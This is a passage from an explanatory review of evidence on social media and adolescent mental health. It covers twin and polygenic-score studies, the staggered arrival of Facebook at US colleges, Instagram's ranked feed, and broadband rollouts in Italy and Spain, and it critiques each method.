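Controlling for the genetic score removes little of the genetic confounding because the scores are so imprecise. Nine scores together explained less than 1% of the variation in media use among the British twins. A method called Gsens tries to correct for this by estimating how much confounding a perfect score would remove.

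A simplified example shows how the correction works. Suppose that use and symptoms correlate at 0.10, and that a genetic score for depression correlates at 0.10 with symptoms and 0.05 with use. The score accounts for 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the link between use and symptoms, or 5% of it. But the score explains only 1% of the variation in symptoms. If genes explain 7%, the score captures a seventh of their influence, so the correction multiplies 0.005 by seven and attributes 35% of the link to genes. If heritability is assumed to be 10%, the correction attributes half of the link to genes, and at 20% it attributes all of it.

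Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Genetic Risk in the Association of Screen Time With Psychiatric Problems*, used Gsens to study the association between screen time and internalizing problems a year later in 4,262 American children aged 9 to 11. They compared estimates based on polygenic scores alone with estimates that assumed two different heritabilities, one from DNA and a much higher one from twins. Ayorech and colleagues did the same with their British sample. Xu, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring genetic confounding of the associations between screen time and depressive symptoms*, followed 3,003 people in the west of England and used only the DNA-based heritability.

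| Study and link | Scores alone | With DNA-based heritability | With twin heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: screen time and internalizing problems | 10% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Ayorech and colleagues: problematic use or victimisation and mental health | 0.6% to 1.8% | 23% to 100% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues: screen time at 16 to 26 and depressive symptoms at 26 | almost none | 13% to 55% | not estimated |

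The percentages are the share of each link that the researchers attributed to genetic confounding. In the American study, this share rises from 42.7% to 100% only because the assumed heritabilities rise, from 7% to 48% for internalizing problems and from 8% to 58% for screen time. Zhang and colleagues treat these as lower and upper bounds, since DNA-based estimates miss rare variants and twin estimates may be too high. Even the lower bound is uncertain, because the 7% for internalizing problems has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero. In a separate test, the link disappeared once the researchers assumed 19%. They also did not allow the remaining effect of screen time to become protective, so the share could not exceed 100%. The link itself was tiny, at 0.03 SD of symptoms per SD of screen time after adjustment for family background.

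The English results are more informative, because some of the links were larger and several remained after the correction. The correction reduced the association between weekday phone, tablet and e-book time at 26 and depressive symptoms from 0.13 to 0.11 SD per SD. For weekend use at 22, it reduced the association from 0.06 to 0.03, which was no longer statistically significant. Xu and colleagues assumed a heritability of 5%, and assuming a higher heritability would have reduced the associations further.

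### Controlling for parents' genes

A child's polygenic score is also correlated with their home environment. Parents with many variants associated with depression pass some of them on, but they may also be depressed and create a more stressful household. Geneticists call this effect of parents' genes on the child's environment genetic nurture. It can make the child's own genes look more influential than they are.

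Controlling for both parents' scores largely deals with this problem. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so among children whose parents have the same scores, differences in the children's own scores come mostly from chance. Controlling for the parents' scores also adjusts the link between social media and mood for family influences correlated with parental genes, but only partly, because these scores are imprecise too.

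Ghirardi and Ferrara used this design in *Social media use-genotype interaction on adolescent mental health*, with data on 2,248 British 14-year-olds and their parents. They controlled for all three family members' scores for poor wellbeing, and for symptoms and peer problems at age 11. Girls with high social media use still had 0.54 SD more depressive symptoms than girls with low use, and the gap for boys was 0.14 SD. The survey measured use and symptoms at the same age, so some of these girls may have turned to social media because they were already depressed.

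Ghirardi and Ferrara also report that the links were strongest among girls with a low genetic propensity for depression. If social media harmed only girls with an inherited vulnerability, the links should be strongest among those with a high propensity. The evidence that the links varied with genetic propensity is clearer for low self-esteem and body dissatisfaction than for depressive symptoms, where the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

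### Whether a genetic link rules out harm

Some readers took the Dutch study as evidence against harm. *Twin studies data and the link between social media and well-being* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called its results "not encouraging for seeing a strong causal connection". Amelink quotes Sametoğlu himself suggesting that social media may be a scapegoat. The paper is more cautious, stating that its design cannot determine whether social media affects wellbeing.

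The paper is right, because a link can be both mostly genetic and entirely causal. Suppose genes influence how much people use social media but have no other connection with mood, and each extra SD of use raises symptoms by 0.07 SD. Identical twins have similar use, so one twin's use predicts the other's symptoms. If use is 72% heritable, that cross-twin correlation is 0.72 × 0.07 = 0.050 in identical pairs and half of that, 0.025, in fraternal pairs. Falconer's formula then puts the genetic part of the link at 2 × (0.050 − 0.025) = 0.050, which is 72% of the total 0.07, even though use causes the whole link.

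The Dutch estimate of 80% is close to that. Pure causation would leave a non-shared part of 0.020. The researchers found 0.014, but the sample is too small to distinguish between the two values. If low mood caused use instead, the genetic share would equal the heritability of symptoms, which was 47%.

The genetic share is also a poor guide to how large an effect could be. Dividing the non-shared part of the Dutch link, 0.014, by the non-shared part of the variation in use, 0.28, gives 0.05. When identical twins differ by one SD in use, the model therefore predicts a difference of 0.05 SD in symptoms, compared with 0.07 SD between unrelated people. Genes account for 80% of the link, but comparing identical twins reduces the possible effect of use by less than a third. This estimate does not support the claim that four fifths of the apparent harm is spurious, though it is imprecise and could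 still reflect confounding by friendships or other experiences that twins don't share.

Polygenic scores raise the same difficulty. A commentary, *Relationships between screen time and childhood attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, argues that ADHD leads to screen time and not the reverse, because children's ADHD scores predict their screen time and screens cannot change their genes. But if screen time worsened attention, variants that make people like screens would be more common among those diagnosed with ADHD, so the ADHD score would include those variants. Zhang and colleagues distinguish genetic confounding from this route, in which genes affect symptoms through screen time. Gsens is meant to estimate only the confounding, which requires assuming that screen time affects symptoms and not the other way round.

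A newer genome-wide study of about 16,000 Norwegian teenagers also tested for causation more directly. In *Screen habits and mental health share genetic roots, study suggests*, the researchers told Brown (2026) that these analyses did not support clear causal relationships and that some genetic links weakened once they accounted for education. They think shared vulnerability explains at least part of the overlap between screen habits and mental disorders, which does not rule out an effect of screen use.

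Twin comparisons can also miss harm that reaches everyone. Suppose social media has led pupils at a school to meet less often after class, raising every pupil's symptom score by 1 point, and heavy use adds another 0.5. A twin who barely uses the apps still has fewer friends to see in person. She scores 0.5 points lower than her heavy-using sister, but the total harm to the sister is 1.5 points. The same limitation applies to any comparison of heavy and light users within one school or generation.

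None of these studies measured the ranking effect. The Dutch questionnaire covered time on five platforms, and the American one combined television, games and other screens. Ranking could produce some of the genetic link. If an inherited tendency to worry makes a girl pause on frightening videos, an engagement-ranked feed will show her more of them, and the resulting anxiety will count as genetic in a twin study even if a chronological feed would have prevented it.

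## Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to US colleges in batches from 2004, which created a natural experiment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the order of the openings to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. Unlike twin studies, this method does not rely on differences in individual use. Even identical twins who differ in their social media use may also differ in their friendships, which leaves some doubt about cause.

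### The rollout and the health survey

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, college students could join only with an email address from a college that already had access. Braghieri and his co-authors attribute the slow expansion to limited server capacity, a wish to seem exclusive and a preference for users who knew each other offline. They took the opening dates of the first 100 colleges from earlier research. For another 675, they used archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest colleges, and they estimate these dates are accurate to within about two days.

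Students joined quickly. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had an average of 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, and a few months later about three quarters of users logged in every day. The researchers compared students by whether Facebook had reached their college, regardless of how much they used it, because a student's loneliness could affect how often she logged in but not when Facebook opened at her college. This resembles the intention-to-treat comparison in a randomized trial, except that the colleges were not chosen at random.

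The health data came from the National College Health Assessment, which the American College Health Association runs twice a year. The researchers had all 17 waves from spring 2000 to spring 2008, and their main analysis covered about 360,000 full-time undergraduates at 420 colleges. They combined 15 questions into an index of poor mental health. Twelve were about problems in the past year, such as hopelessness, anxiety disorder, bulimia and attempted suicide, and three were about a depression diagnosis, therapy and antidepressants. One unit of the index is one standard deviation of scores among students before Facebook arrived.

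To protect privacy, the association withheld the colleges' names and the exact dates they gained access to Facebook, and supplied only the semester. The colleges therefore fall into four groups, which gained access in spring 2004, fall 2004, spring 2005 and fall 2005.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change at a college that gains access with the change over the same period at a college still waiting for it:

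effect = (after − before, with Facebook) − (after − before, without Facebook)

In an invented example, Facebook opens at college A in fall 2004 and at college B a year later. Both colleges measure their students' average symptom score in two successive springs.

| College | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Facebook from fall 2004) | 12 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
| B (no Facebook yet) | 10 | 11 | +1.0 |

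The estimated effect is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 points. Comparing only the 2005 scores would give 2.5 points, but most of that gap existed before Facebook arrived. Comparing college A with its own past would give 1.5 points, which includes the effect of whatever also made students at college B feel worse. Subtracting one college's change from the other's removes lasting differences between the colleges, including the kinds of students they attract, and anything that affects both equally, such as a weak job market.

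With hundreds of colleges, researchers do the same thing with a regression:

index = college's usual level + general level in that survey wave + β × F + student characteristics + error

F is 1 if the college has Facebook when the student answers and 0 if it does not, and β is the estimated effect.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without Facebook, the score at college A would have risen by the same 1.0 points as at college B. The colleges can start at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened at college A without Facebook. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in points or in percentages. The score at college B rose by 10%. If the score at college A would also have risen by 10% without Facebook, it would have reached 13.2, and the effect would be 0.3 points instead of 0.5. The two versions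 agree when the colleges start at the same level, so a large initial gap is a reason for caution even though the method subtracts it.

Braghieri and colleagues tested the assumption by looking at up to eight semesters before Facebook's arrival. If students at the early colleges had already been getting worse relative to the others, the gap would have widened during those years. It barely changed and showed no visible trend. They also let each of the four groups follow its own straight-line trend, which lowered their main estimate only from 0.085 to 0.077 SD.

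Another check compared students at the same college in the same survey wave. In early 2006, a Harvard senior had been able to use Facebook for more than three semesters, and a first-year student for only one. Both would have experienced any event that affected the whole college, so this comparison works even if colleges were on different trends. Each extra semester of access was associated with a 0.024 SD increase in the index. But the check does assume that the gap between seniors and first-years would otherwise have stayed the same. If graduates' job prospects had worsened during those years, the seniors' worries could look like an effect of longer access.

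### The problem of staggered start dates

When colleges gain access at different times, the standard regression also uses colleges that already have Facebook as a comparison group for new ones. This biases the estimate if the effect grows over time. Suppose Facebook raises symptoms by 0.5 points in its first year at a college and by 1.0 point from the second year on. When it opens at college B, symptoms there rise by 0.5. They also rise by 0.5 at college A, which is entering its second year with Facebook. Subtracting A's change from B's gives an estimated effect of zero, although Facebook has harmed students at both colleges.

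Newer methods compare each college only with colleges that did not yet have Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues used four of these methods and got estimates of 0.075, 0.107, 0.113 and 0.164 SD. The three larger estimates were statistically significant, but the smallest was not, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22. These methods can track the effect for only two semesters after the semester Facebook arrived, because by fall 2005 no group of colleges was still without it.

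The choice of method matters more when researchers estimate the effect separately for each semester. Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, quotes the economist Scott Cunningham on this below *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), his critique of the study on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Cunningham points out that the older method shows no significant effect in the semester-by-semester version, and concludes that researchers doing the study five years earlier would have found nothing. His conclusion is too strong, because the older method's overall estimate, 0.085 SD, was significant.

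### What changed after Facebook arrived

The main estimate of 0.085 SD has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. It averages over all students, including those who never joined Facebook. If Facebook affected only the roughly 85% who joined, the effect on them would be 0.10 SD. But students without an account may also have suffered, for instance by missing plans that friends made on the site. A comparison of whole colleges includes such harm. Braghieri and colleagues put the average effect at about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

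They also estimated how many students crossed a clinical threshold for depression, though the original survey did not include a standard depression scale. In 2022 they gave 507 college students both the old questions and the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening test on which a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. They used the responses to build a formula that predicts such a score from the old questions, then applied it to the students of the 2000s. The predicted share above the threshold rose by about 2 percentage points, from 25%. The same approach for anxiety gave a rise of about 2 points, from 16%. Other prediction methods give nearly the same rise for depression but different starting levels, one as high as 42%. The 2-point rise is therefore more reliable than the researchers' description of it as a 9% increase, which depends on the starting level.

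Hopelessness, severe depression and anxiety disorder rose most, by 0.07 to 0.08 SD each, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed. Braghieri said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, that the result for eating disorders had surprised him, and suggested that younger teenagers might be more vulnerable to these disorders. After correction for testing 15 questions, none of the individual results was significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is stronger for the index than for any one condition.

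The effects seem to have grown with time. The researchers estimate that five semesters of access raised the shares of students recently diagnosed with depression, in therapy for it, and on antidepressants by about 1.5 percentage points each, from starting levels between 3% and 5%.

Some students were also more susceptible. The researchers used age, sex, race, height and other traits that Facebook could not change to predict which students were most likely to have ever had a mental health diagnosis. Symptoms rose by 0.138 SD in the fifth of students with the highest predicted risk and by 0.068 SD in the fifth with the lowest. Ghirardi and Ferrara's genetic results suggested the opposite, but a polygenic score is a very different measure from a prediction based on traits such as age and sex.

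The share of students who said that depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder had hurt their academic performance also rose, by 3 percentage points from 13%. The effect on students' reported grade averages was small and imprecisely estimated. Those averages are a weak test, because students reported only a broad letter grade and had done much of the work behind it before Facebook arrived.

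Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who had felt severely depressed at least once in the past year by about 3 percentage points, which the researchers compared with a 12-point rise among US students between 2000 and 2019. Attributing a quarter of that rise to Facebook requires assuming that students' use of the site and its effects stayed constant after 2005, and that harm does not build up with longer use. The researchers' own results for length of access cast doubt on the last assumption, and both Braghieri and Makarin told Hendrix to treat the figure with caution.

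In *The Shores of Academia*, the critic Stein asks why the rise of social media does not appear in depression trends between 2003 and 2008. If the estimate of Facebook's effect is right, severe depression among students should have risen noticeably as Facebook spread, unless something else was lowering it. Difference-in-differences cannot settle this because it removes changes common to all colleges.

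### Social comparison as the channel

Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook harmed students mainly by making it easier to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. They looked at students who might feel left out or worse off, and found that the effect was significantly larger for those who lived off campus and those with credit card debt. It was also somewhat larger, but not significantly so, for students who had jobs, were overweight or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students in all these groups could be more vulnerable for other reasons, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for one of these, predicted risk of mental illness.

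The survey also asked students how much they thought others drank. After Facebook arrived, the share who believed that the typical student at their college drank every day rose by about 4 percentage points, from 38%. The share who reported drinking daily themselves stayed at about 4%. Beliefs about drug use did not change significantly, which is consistent with profiles at the time often showing drinking and very rarely showing drugs. Beliefs about drinking changed most among students who lived off campus and so saw less of their classmates' evenings in person.

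These results are good evidence that Facebook distorted students' beliefs about their peers' social lives. They don't show that the distorted beliefs caused the depression, because the researchers could not observe whether the students whose beliefs changed were the ones whose mood fell.

The evidence against other channels is less conclusive. The share of students who described the internet or computer games as a problem rose 2.3 percentage points from 52%. The increase was not statistically significant, but some harm through distraction is still possible. The researchers also found no significant change in drug use, relationships or sexual assault that could explain the results.

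### Selective colleges came first

Facebook generally reached colleges with higher-scoring students first. Braghieri and colleagues report that 93% of the colleges in the first group ranked in the top fifth for incoming students' test scores, compared with 7% in the last. This non-random order would make a comparison of colleges at a single moment unreliable, as ParentData explains, but it is less of a problem for a comparison of changes over time.

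Eckles doubts that the changes are comparable either. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group scored about 0.09 SD worse on the index than those in the last, a gap as large as the estimated effect. He argues that if students at Harvard and Duke had a higher underlying risk of mental illness than students at community colleges, their mental health might also have changed differently without Facebook. He adds that the confidence intervals in the test of earlier trends are wide enough to allow for considerable bias.

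Makarin responded to this kind of objection in his interview with Hendrix, saying that a rival cause would have had to reach the same groups of colleges in the same order and at the same time as Facebook. This rules out most one-off events, but other causes are still possible. Eckles suggests that students at elite colleges were also adopting other internet services faster. A reader of his post raised the 2004 presidential election, which took place when only the first two groups had Facebook, and Eckles agreed that campaigns may matter more to students at some colleges than at others.

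The study's appendix contains several checks that bear on the dispute.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.085 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Without the first group of colleges | 0.059 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Without the last group of colleges | 0.084 | −0.002 to 0.17 |
| Each region on its own path over time | 0.071 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| More selective groups on their own path | 0.078 | −0.01 to 0.16 |

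Eckles emphasizes that the result is no longer statistically significant if either the first or the last group of colleges is left out, so it relies on comparing very different colleges. The researchers replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students had access to Facebook the longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability would make the parallel-trends assumption harder to believe.

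Both points are reasonable, but leaving out the last group hardly changes the estimate and mostly makes it less precise. Leaving out the first group lowers it by about 30%, which could easily be chance, as Eckles accepts. All the estimates point towards harm, and none is close in size to the raw gaps in surveys that compare adolescents with and without mental health conditions. But all four alternative versions are also compatible with no effect, so the case for harm is weaker than the main confidence interval suggests. The comparison of seniors with first-years at the same college avoids Eckles's objection, and he says he has not yet assessed it.

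### Uneven coverage and self-reported symptoms

Colleges volunteered for the health survey and could skip any wave. According to the appendix, 224 colleges took part before Facebook reached them and 318 afterwards. With 420 colleges in all, only about 120 can have done both. The others help to estimate the general trend in students' mental health, but not how a college changed when Facebook arrived. Because the changing mix of colleges affects the estimate, the researchers prefer to compare each college with itself. This gives an estimate of 0.085 SD, down from 0.124 SD when they compared the four groups without tracking individual colleges.

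Students could also decline to answer, and the response rate averaged 37% in the waves for which it is known. If Facebook had made unhappy students more willing to fill in a long health questionnaire, the index would have risen without any change in mood. The researchers found almost no change in respondents' age, sex, race or other fixed traits after Facebook arrived. This makes such a shift in who responded less likely but doesn't rule it out, because students of the same age and sex can differ widely in how they feel.

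Every outcome was self-reported, including diagnoses and treatment. Facebook might have made students more willing to admit to depression, for example by reducing stigma. The researchers found no mention of stigma and mental health in college newspaper articles about Facebook. After Facebook arrived, students did not leave fewer mental health questions blank or report more sexual assaults or illegal drug use, which they might also have been reluctant to disclose.

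The researchers also ran a placebo test on an outcome that Facebook should have affected little or not at all, an index of physical problems such as asthma and diabetes. The index rose by 0.032 SD, which was not statistically significant. If Facebook had only made students more willing to report problems of every kind, the physical index should have risen about as much as the mental one. The difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance, so the test is evidence against a general change in reporting but does not rule it out.

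### A site without a ranked feed

Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed when it spread through the colleges. At first it had no feed at all, and students visited one another's profiles to see what was new. The News Feed, which gathered friends' updates on the home page, launched on September 5, 2006, according to Fortune (2016). HuffPost describes it as personalized from the start, but the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) dates the algorithm for ordering status updates to 2009, a year after the survey data end.

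The last survey waves include students who had the News Feed, but every group of colleges had Facebook by then. The comparisons between colleges with and without access therefore come from before the News Feed launched. The estimates for five semesters of access are an exception, because students who had used the site for that long answered in fall 2006 or later.

The study therefore estimates an access effect and provides no direct evidence about the ranking effect. The students were about 21 on average and used Facebook on computers, at a time when it had few close rivals. Braghieri and colleagues argue that ranking, video and smartphones may since have made the harm worse, but they acknowledge that a wider audience could weaken comparisons with close peers, and they cannot test either idea with their data.

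Makarin, however, told Hendrix that because the harm appeared before algorithms did, something in the nature of social media may be causing it. If he is right, returning to a chronological feed would leave part of the harm in place, because students would still see flattering versions of their classmates' lives. A 2018 trial paid people to leave Facebook for a month, when its feed was already ranked. It found an effect on depression of 0.09 SD, similar to the 0.07 SD effect on severe depression in the college study. This suggests that ranking had not greatly increased the harm, but the evidence is weak because the two studies differ in their participants and methods. Instagram's later switch to a ranked feed allows a more direct test, because its users already had access when the ordering changed.

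## Natural experiments with fast internet and Instagram's ranked feed

Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, when it began ranking the same posts by predicted interest. It later added recommended posts from strangers to the main feed.

### Instagram's switch in 2016

*The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) studied Instagram's switch to a ranked feed using the LISS panel, an annual survey of the same Dutch households. It used difference-in-differences to compare people who had an Instagram account with people who had accounts on other platforms, and found that the ranked feed worsened teenagers' mental health. Falling stigma or a greater willingness to report problems did not explain the result. The paper's evidence on mechanisms suggests that the algorithm promoted posts that led users to compare themselves unfavorably with others.

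Instagram users chose to join, so their symptoms may have changed differently from non-users' even without the ranked feed, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption. Suppose 70% of the teenagers on Instagram are girls, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose also that, for reasons unrelated to any feed, girls' symptom scores rise by 1 point after 2016 and boys' by 0.2. The average then rises by 0.76 points in the Instagram group and 0.52 in the other, so the estimated effect is 0.24 points even if ranking did nothing. Comparing girls with girls would remove this bias, but it would not help if Instagram attracted teenagers who cared more about their looks and life was getting harder for them in particular.

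Instagram also launched Stories, photos and videos that vanish after a day, in August 2016, a couple of months after the ranked feed reached most users. A yearly survey can't separate the effects of two changes that reached the same people in the same summer. The evidence on social comparison doesn't separate them either, because Stories also show teenagers what their friends are doing without them.

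The comparison platforms were changing as well. Twitter began ranking its timeline in early 2016, and Facebook changed its ranking that June to favor posts from friends and family. Many Instagram users were also on Facebook, so some of these changes would have affected both groups and cancelled out. Any that mattered more to the comparison group would bias the result. What the study estimates is therefore:

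estimate = effect of ranking + effect of Stories − effect of changes on other platforms + difference in underlying trends

If ranking raised symptoms by 0.3 points, Stories by 0.2 and the changes elsewhere by 0.1, and the trends differed by 0.24 as in the example above, the estimate would be 0.64 points, more than twice the true effect of ranking. With other values, the estimate could be too small. Checking whether the two groups were moving in parallel before 2016 would help with the difference in trends, but it would not separate the effect of Stories from that of ranking.

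Facebook reached colleges at different times, but Instagram's switch to a ranked feed was a single event, so anything else that affected its users in 2016 could also explain Mandile's result. The result is some evidence that ranking harms teenagers, and it comes from the only natural experiment here that tests this, but it is too fragile to show how large the effect is.

### Using distance from a telephone exchange

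A larger group of studies examines the spread of fast internet, which reached some places years before others. Telephone companies connected richer and more urban areas first, and mental health may differ there for other reasons. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects who gets fast internet but has no other connection with changes in mental health.

Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Net?*, found a natural experiment in Italy's old telephone network. Companies could offer ADSL, an early form of broadband, only in towns with a fibre link to a major telephone exchange. The exchanges long predated the internet, and a link cost more the farther away the town was. ADSL spread from 117 of about 8,100 Italian municipalities at the end of 2000 to about half by the end of 2005, and towns close to an exchange tended to get it sooner.

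The calculation has two stages. The first measures how much more broadband coverage grew in towns near an exchange than in distant ones. The second measures how much more mental health diagnoses grew there. Dividing one by the other gives the effect:

effect of broadband = extra growth in diagnoses / extra growth in coverage

Suppose coverage rises by 70 percentage points in nearby towns and 50 in distant ones, while the share of towns recording a case of depression rises by 10 points among nearby towns and 6 among distant ones. Nearby towns then have 20 points more growth in coverage and 4 points more growth in the share recording a case, so moving from no coverage to full coverage raises a town's chance of recording a case by 4 / 0.20 = 20 points. Researchers make the same adjustment when they divide a trial's result by the compliance rate.

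This works only if distance affects the change in diagnoses solely through broadband, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Donati and colleagues mention that the number of Italian hospitals admitting psychiatric patients for long stays fell from 1,064 to 930 between 2005 and 2013, which could violate this condition. If the closures mostly affected remote areas, doctors would have recorded fewer cases among people living far from an exchange, whether or not those people had broadband. If this accounted for 2 of the 4 points in the example, the true effect would be 10 points instead of 20. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five.

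Nobody can prove that the restriction holds, but researchers can look for signs that it doesn't. Donati and colleagues allowed each region to follow its own path over time, since regions run Italian healthcare, and adjusted for population, unemployment, education, distance from the provincial capital and other factors. They also looked at towns that still had no ADSL in 2005. Distance should not have mattered there yet, and it did not predict diagnoses, although it did in towns that had ADSL. This is a good test, but the towns without broadband were probably more remote than the rest and may have differed in other ways.

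### What Italian hospital records show

The records cover every hospital patient born between 1974 and 1995 who received a mental health diagnosis between 2001 and 2013. Broadband had no significant effect for all ages combined, but it had large effects among people born between 1985 and 1995, who were 6 to 16 when it began to spread. The table gives the estimated change in a town's yearly chance of recording at least one case when broadband coverage rises from 0 to 100%.

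| Diagnosis | Males born 1985–1995 | Females born 1985–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | +37 points | +13 (not significant) |
| Drug abuse or addiction | +26 | +14 |
| Eating disorder | −4 (not significant) | +26 |
| Personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | +52 | +40 |
| Sleep disorder | −3 (not significant) | +9 |

These figures track whether a town has any cases, not any one person's risk, so a small town that goes from no cases to one counts as much as a town that goes from none to ten. When the researchers counted patients instead, full coverage raised the number of young males diagnosed with depression or anxiety by about 45%.

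Hospital records avoid the problem of students becoming more willing to report problems on a questionnaire. Families could still learn about depression online and seek help sooner, but Donati and colleagues also found increases in self-harm and compulsory admissions, which greater awareness can hardly explain. Hospital closures or better psychiatric care would presumably have affected the older group, born between 1974 and 1984, as well, yet their diagnoses did not rise significantly. The results for this group do include a significant fall of 18 points for sleep disorders among women, although the paper describes the group as showing no significant relationship. This fall is hard to explain and suggests that some of the other estimates may be less reliable than they look.

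The estimates are also suspiciously large. The estimated effect on young males' depression and anxiety is 37 points with the instrument, but only 0.2 points when coverage and diagnoses are compared directly. Donati and colleagues offer two explanations. Richer towns got broadband early and may have had fewer disorders, which would hide harm in the direct comparison. The instrument also measures the effect only in towns whose coverage depended on their distance from an exchange, and people there may have responded differently.

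The numbers only make sense if the second explanation is at least partly right. Broadband's estimated effect on drug abuse among young females is 14 percentage points, almost three times the average chance of about 5% that a town recorded such a case. Average coverage was 65%, so if the estimate applied to every town, broadband would account for about 9 points, more than the 5-point total. The published version, *Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025), gives a more believable overall figure, an increase of 0.08 SD in the prevalence of mental disorders in the younger group. It attributes the effect mainly to people exposed before the age of 20. The 0.08 SD figure is close to the Facebook study's 0.085 SD, but the similarity means little because one describes how common diagnoses were in a population and the other describes how students scored on a questionnaire.

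### Fibre in Spain, and a difference between girls and boys

The Italian data end in 2013. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) covers Spain from 2007 to 2019, when teenagers were taking up Instagram and video streaming. Its instrument is the number of fibre-optic lines that companies had installed in each province by the previous year, whether or not anyone was using them.

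Telefónica, the dominant company, built far more fibre lines than it needed, and built them fastest where rivals had taken its broadband customers. In 2007 it had 36% of the ADSL market in Albacete and 80% in Teruel, two thinly populated provinces. By 2014 it had added 16 fibre lines per 100 inhabitants in Albacete and 1.6 in Teruel. Competition for broadband customers has no obvious link with adolescent depression, and the researchers found no general relationship between when fibre was installed and a province's earlier wealth, density or adolescent mental health. This makes the exclusion restriction plausible, though companies might also have built faster where they expected young families to move in.

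Hospital diagnoses of behavioral and mental health problems rose by 35% among girls aged 15 to 19 for a one-standard-deviation increase in fibre use. The estimate for boys was about a third as large and not statistically significant. For both sexes together, the rise was 24.5%, significant only at the 10% level. Cases of self-harm and attempted suicide among girls more than doubled. The researchers found no significant effects at ages 20 to 24. The data cover few provinces and these diagnoses are rare, so the sizes of these effects and the difference between girls and boys are uncertain.

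Other studies report stronger effects on girls and women. The economist Marta Golin used the layout of the German telephone network in a similar way, but with survey answers instead of hospital records. Donati and colleagues write that she found broadband worsened mental health only among women, with larger effects in younger cohorts, and that it reduced sleep quality and the ability to socialize. Marginal Revolution's *Social media and female mental health* (2022) quotes the abstract of a Canadian study by Elaine Guo of the University of Toronto, in which fast wireless internet raised severe mental health conditions among teenage girls by 90% relative to boys. Conditions that social media had no clear way to affect did not change. Because the 90% figure compares girls with boys, we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from girls getting worse or boys getting better, or whether boys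 were harmed too.

Haidt and Rausch conclude from the studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that the harm fell disproportionately on women and girls. The Italian results don't fit this well. Depression and anxiety, drug abuse and personality disorders all increased more among young males there, and only eating and sleep disorders rose specifically among young females. The difference could reflect the period, since visual platforms popular with girls came later, or how doctors in each country diagnose boys.

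### Fast internet changes more than feeds

These results are evidence about social media only under a second, much stricter exclusion restriction, that fast internet affects mental health only through social media. Fast internet plainly has other effects. It makes online games playable and gives teenagers access to films, gambling and pornography in their bedrooms. It also helps with homework and brings jobs to the area.

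Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that the argument depends on fast internet having greatly increased social media use. They consider this reasonable because photos and videos used to load so slowly. The assumption is probably true, but it isn't enough to isolate the effect of social media. Suppose broadband adds an hour of social media and an hour of gaming to a teenager's day, and her symptom score rises by 0.6 points. Dividing that rise by the extra hour of social media gives an estimated harm of 0.6 points per hour, even if late-night gaming caused 0.4 points of the rise.

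Social media is an unlikely explanation for much of the harm in Italy, given the period studied. Facebook had fewer than 5 million Italian users at the start of 2009 and around 20 million at the end of 2011, so few of the young patients can have been using it in the early years. Donati and colleagues take their results as evidence that other online activities can damage mental health, so citing the study against ranked feeds nearly reverses what it suggests.

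The Spanish study comes closer because it also used surveys of pupils aged 14 to 18 to find out what changed in their lives. Fibre increased compulsive internet use and cut into sleep, homework and time with family and friends, and girls accounted for these effects. Girls' relationships with their parents also got worse. Critics of engagement-ranked feeds would predict all of this, but watching series can replace sleep and family time as easily as Instagram can. Netflix and HBO spread in Spain from 2015, and Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues list both among the platforms whose growth accompanied fibre.

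They found no effect on online bullying, whereas an American study that Haidt and Rausch cite linked broadband's effects on suicidal behavior to cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction in girls and to lost sleep in boys. Research from England is more specific to social media, because it associated the harm to adolescents' wellbeing with social networking sites. The harm was strongest among those online for more than five hours a day, but comparing heavy and light users within a connected area reintroduces self-selection.

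Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, in which broadband in the United States improved wellbeing and reduced suicides between 2000 and 2008. The researchers attributed this mainly to lower unemployment and poverty. If fast internet helps parents find work while its feeds harm their children, a rollout study measures only the net effect, which could understate the harm from the feeds. The rollout studies make it likely that fast internet worsened the mental health of some young people, but they don't show how much of that harm came from social media, let alone from ranking.

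### What a better rollout study would need

Platforms commonly release new features to some users before others, so a company could turn its next major ranking change into a far better natural experiment with little extra effort. It would introduce the change to one region at a time, in random order, several months apart. It would also have to launch other features on a different schedule. Otherwise, as with Stories, researchers would struggle to separate their effects from those of the ranking change.

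It could instead choose individual users at random, which gives more precise results because people in the same region tend to resemble one another. But users affect each other. If ranking rewards glamorous photos, a girl's classmates may start posting more of them, and she will see them even if her own feed is still chronological. Switching the feed for a whole region at once would capture that effect, as well as any decline in the time friends spend together in person.

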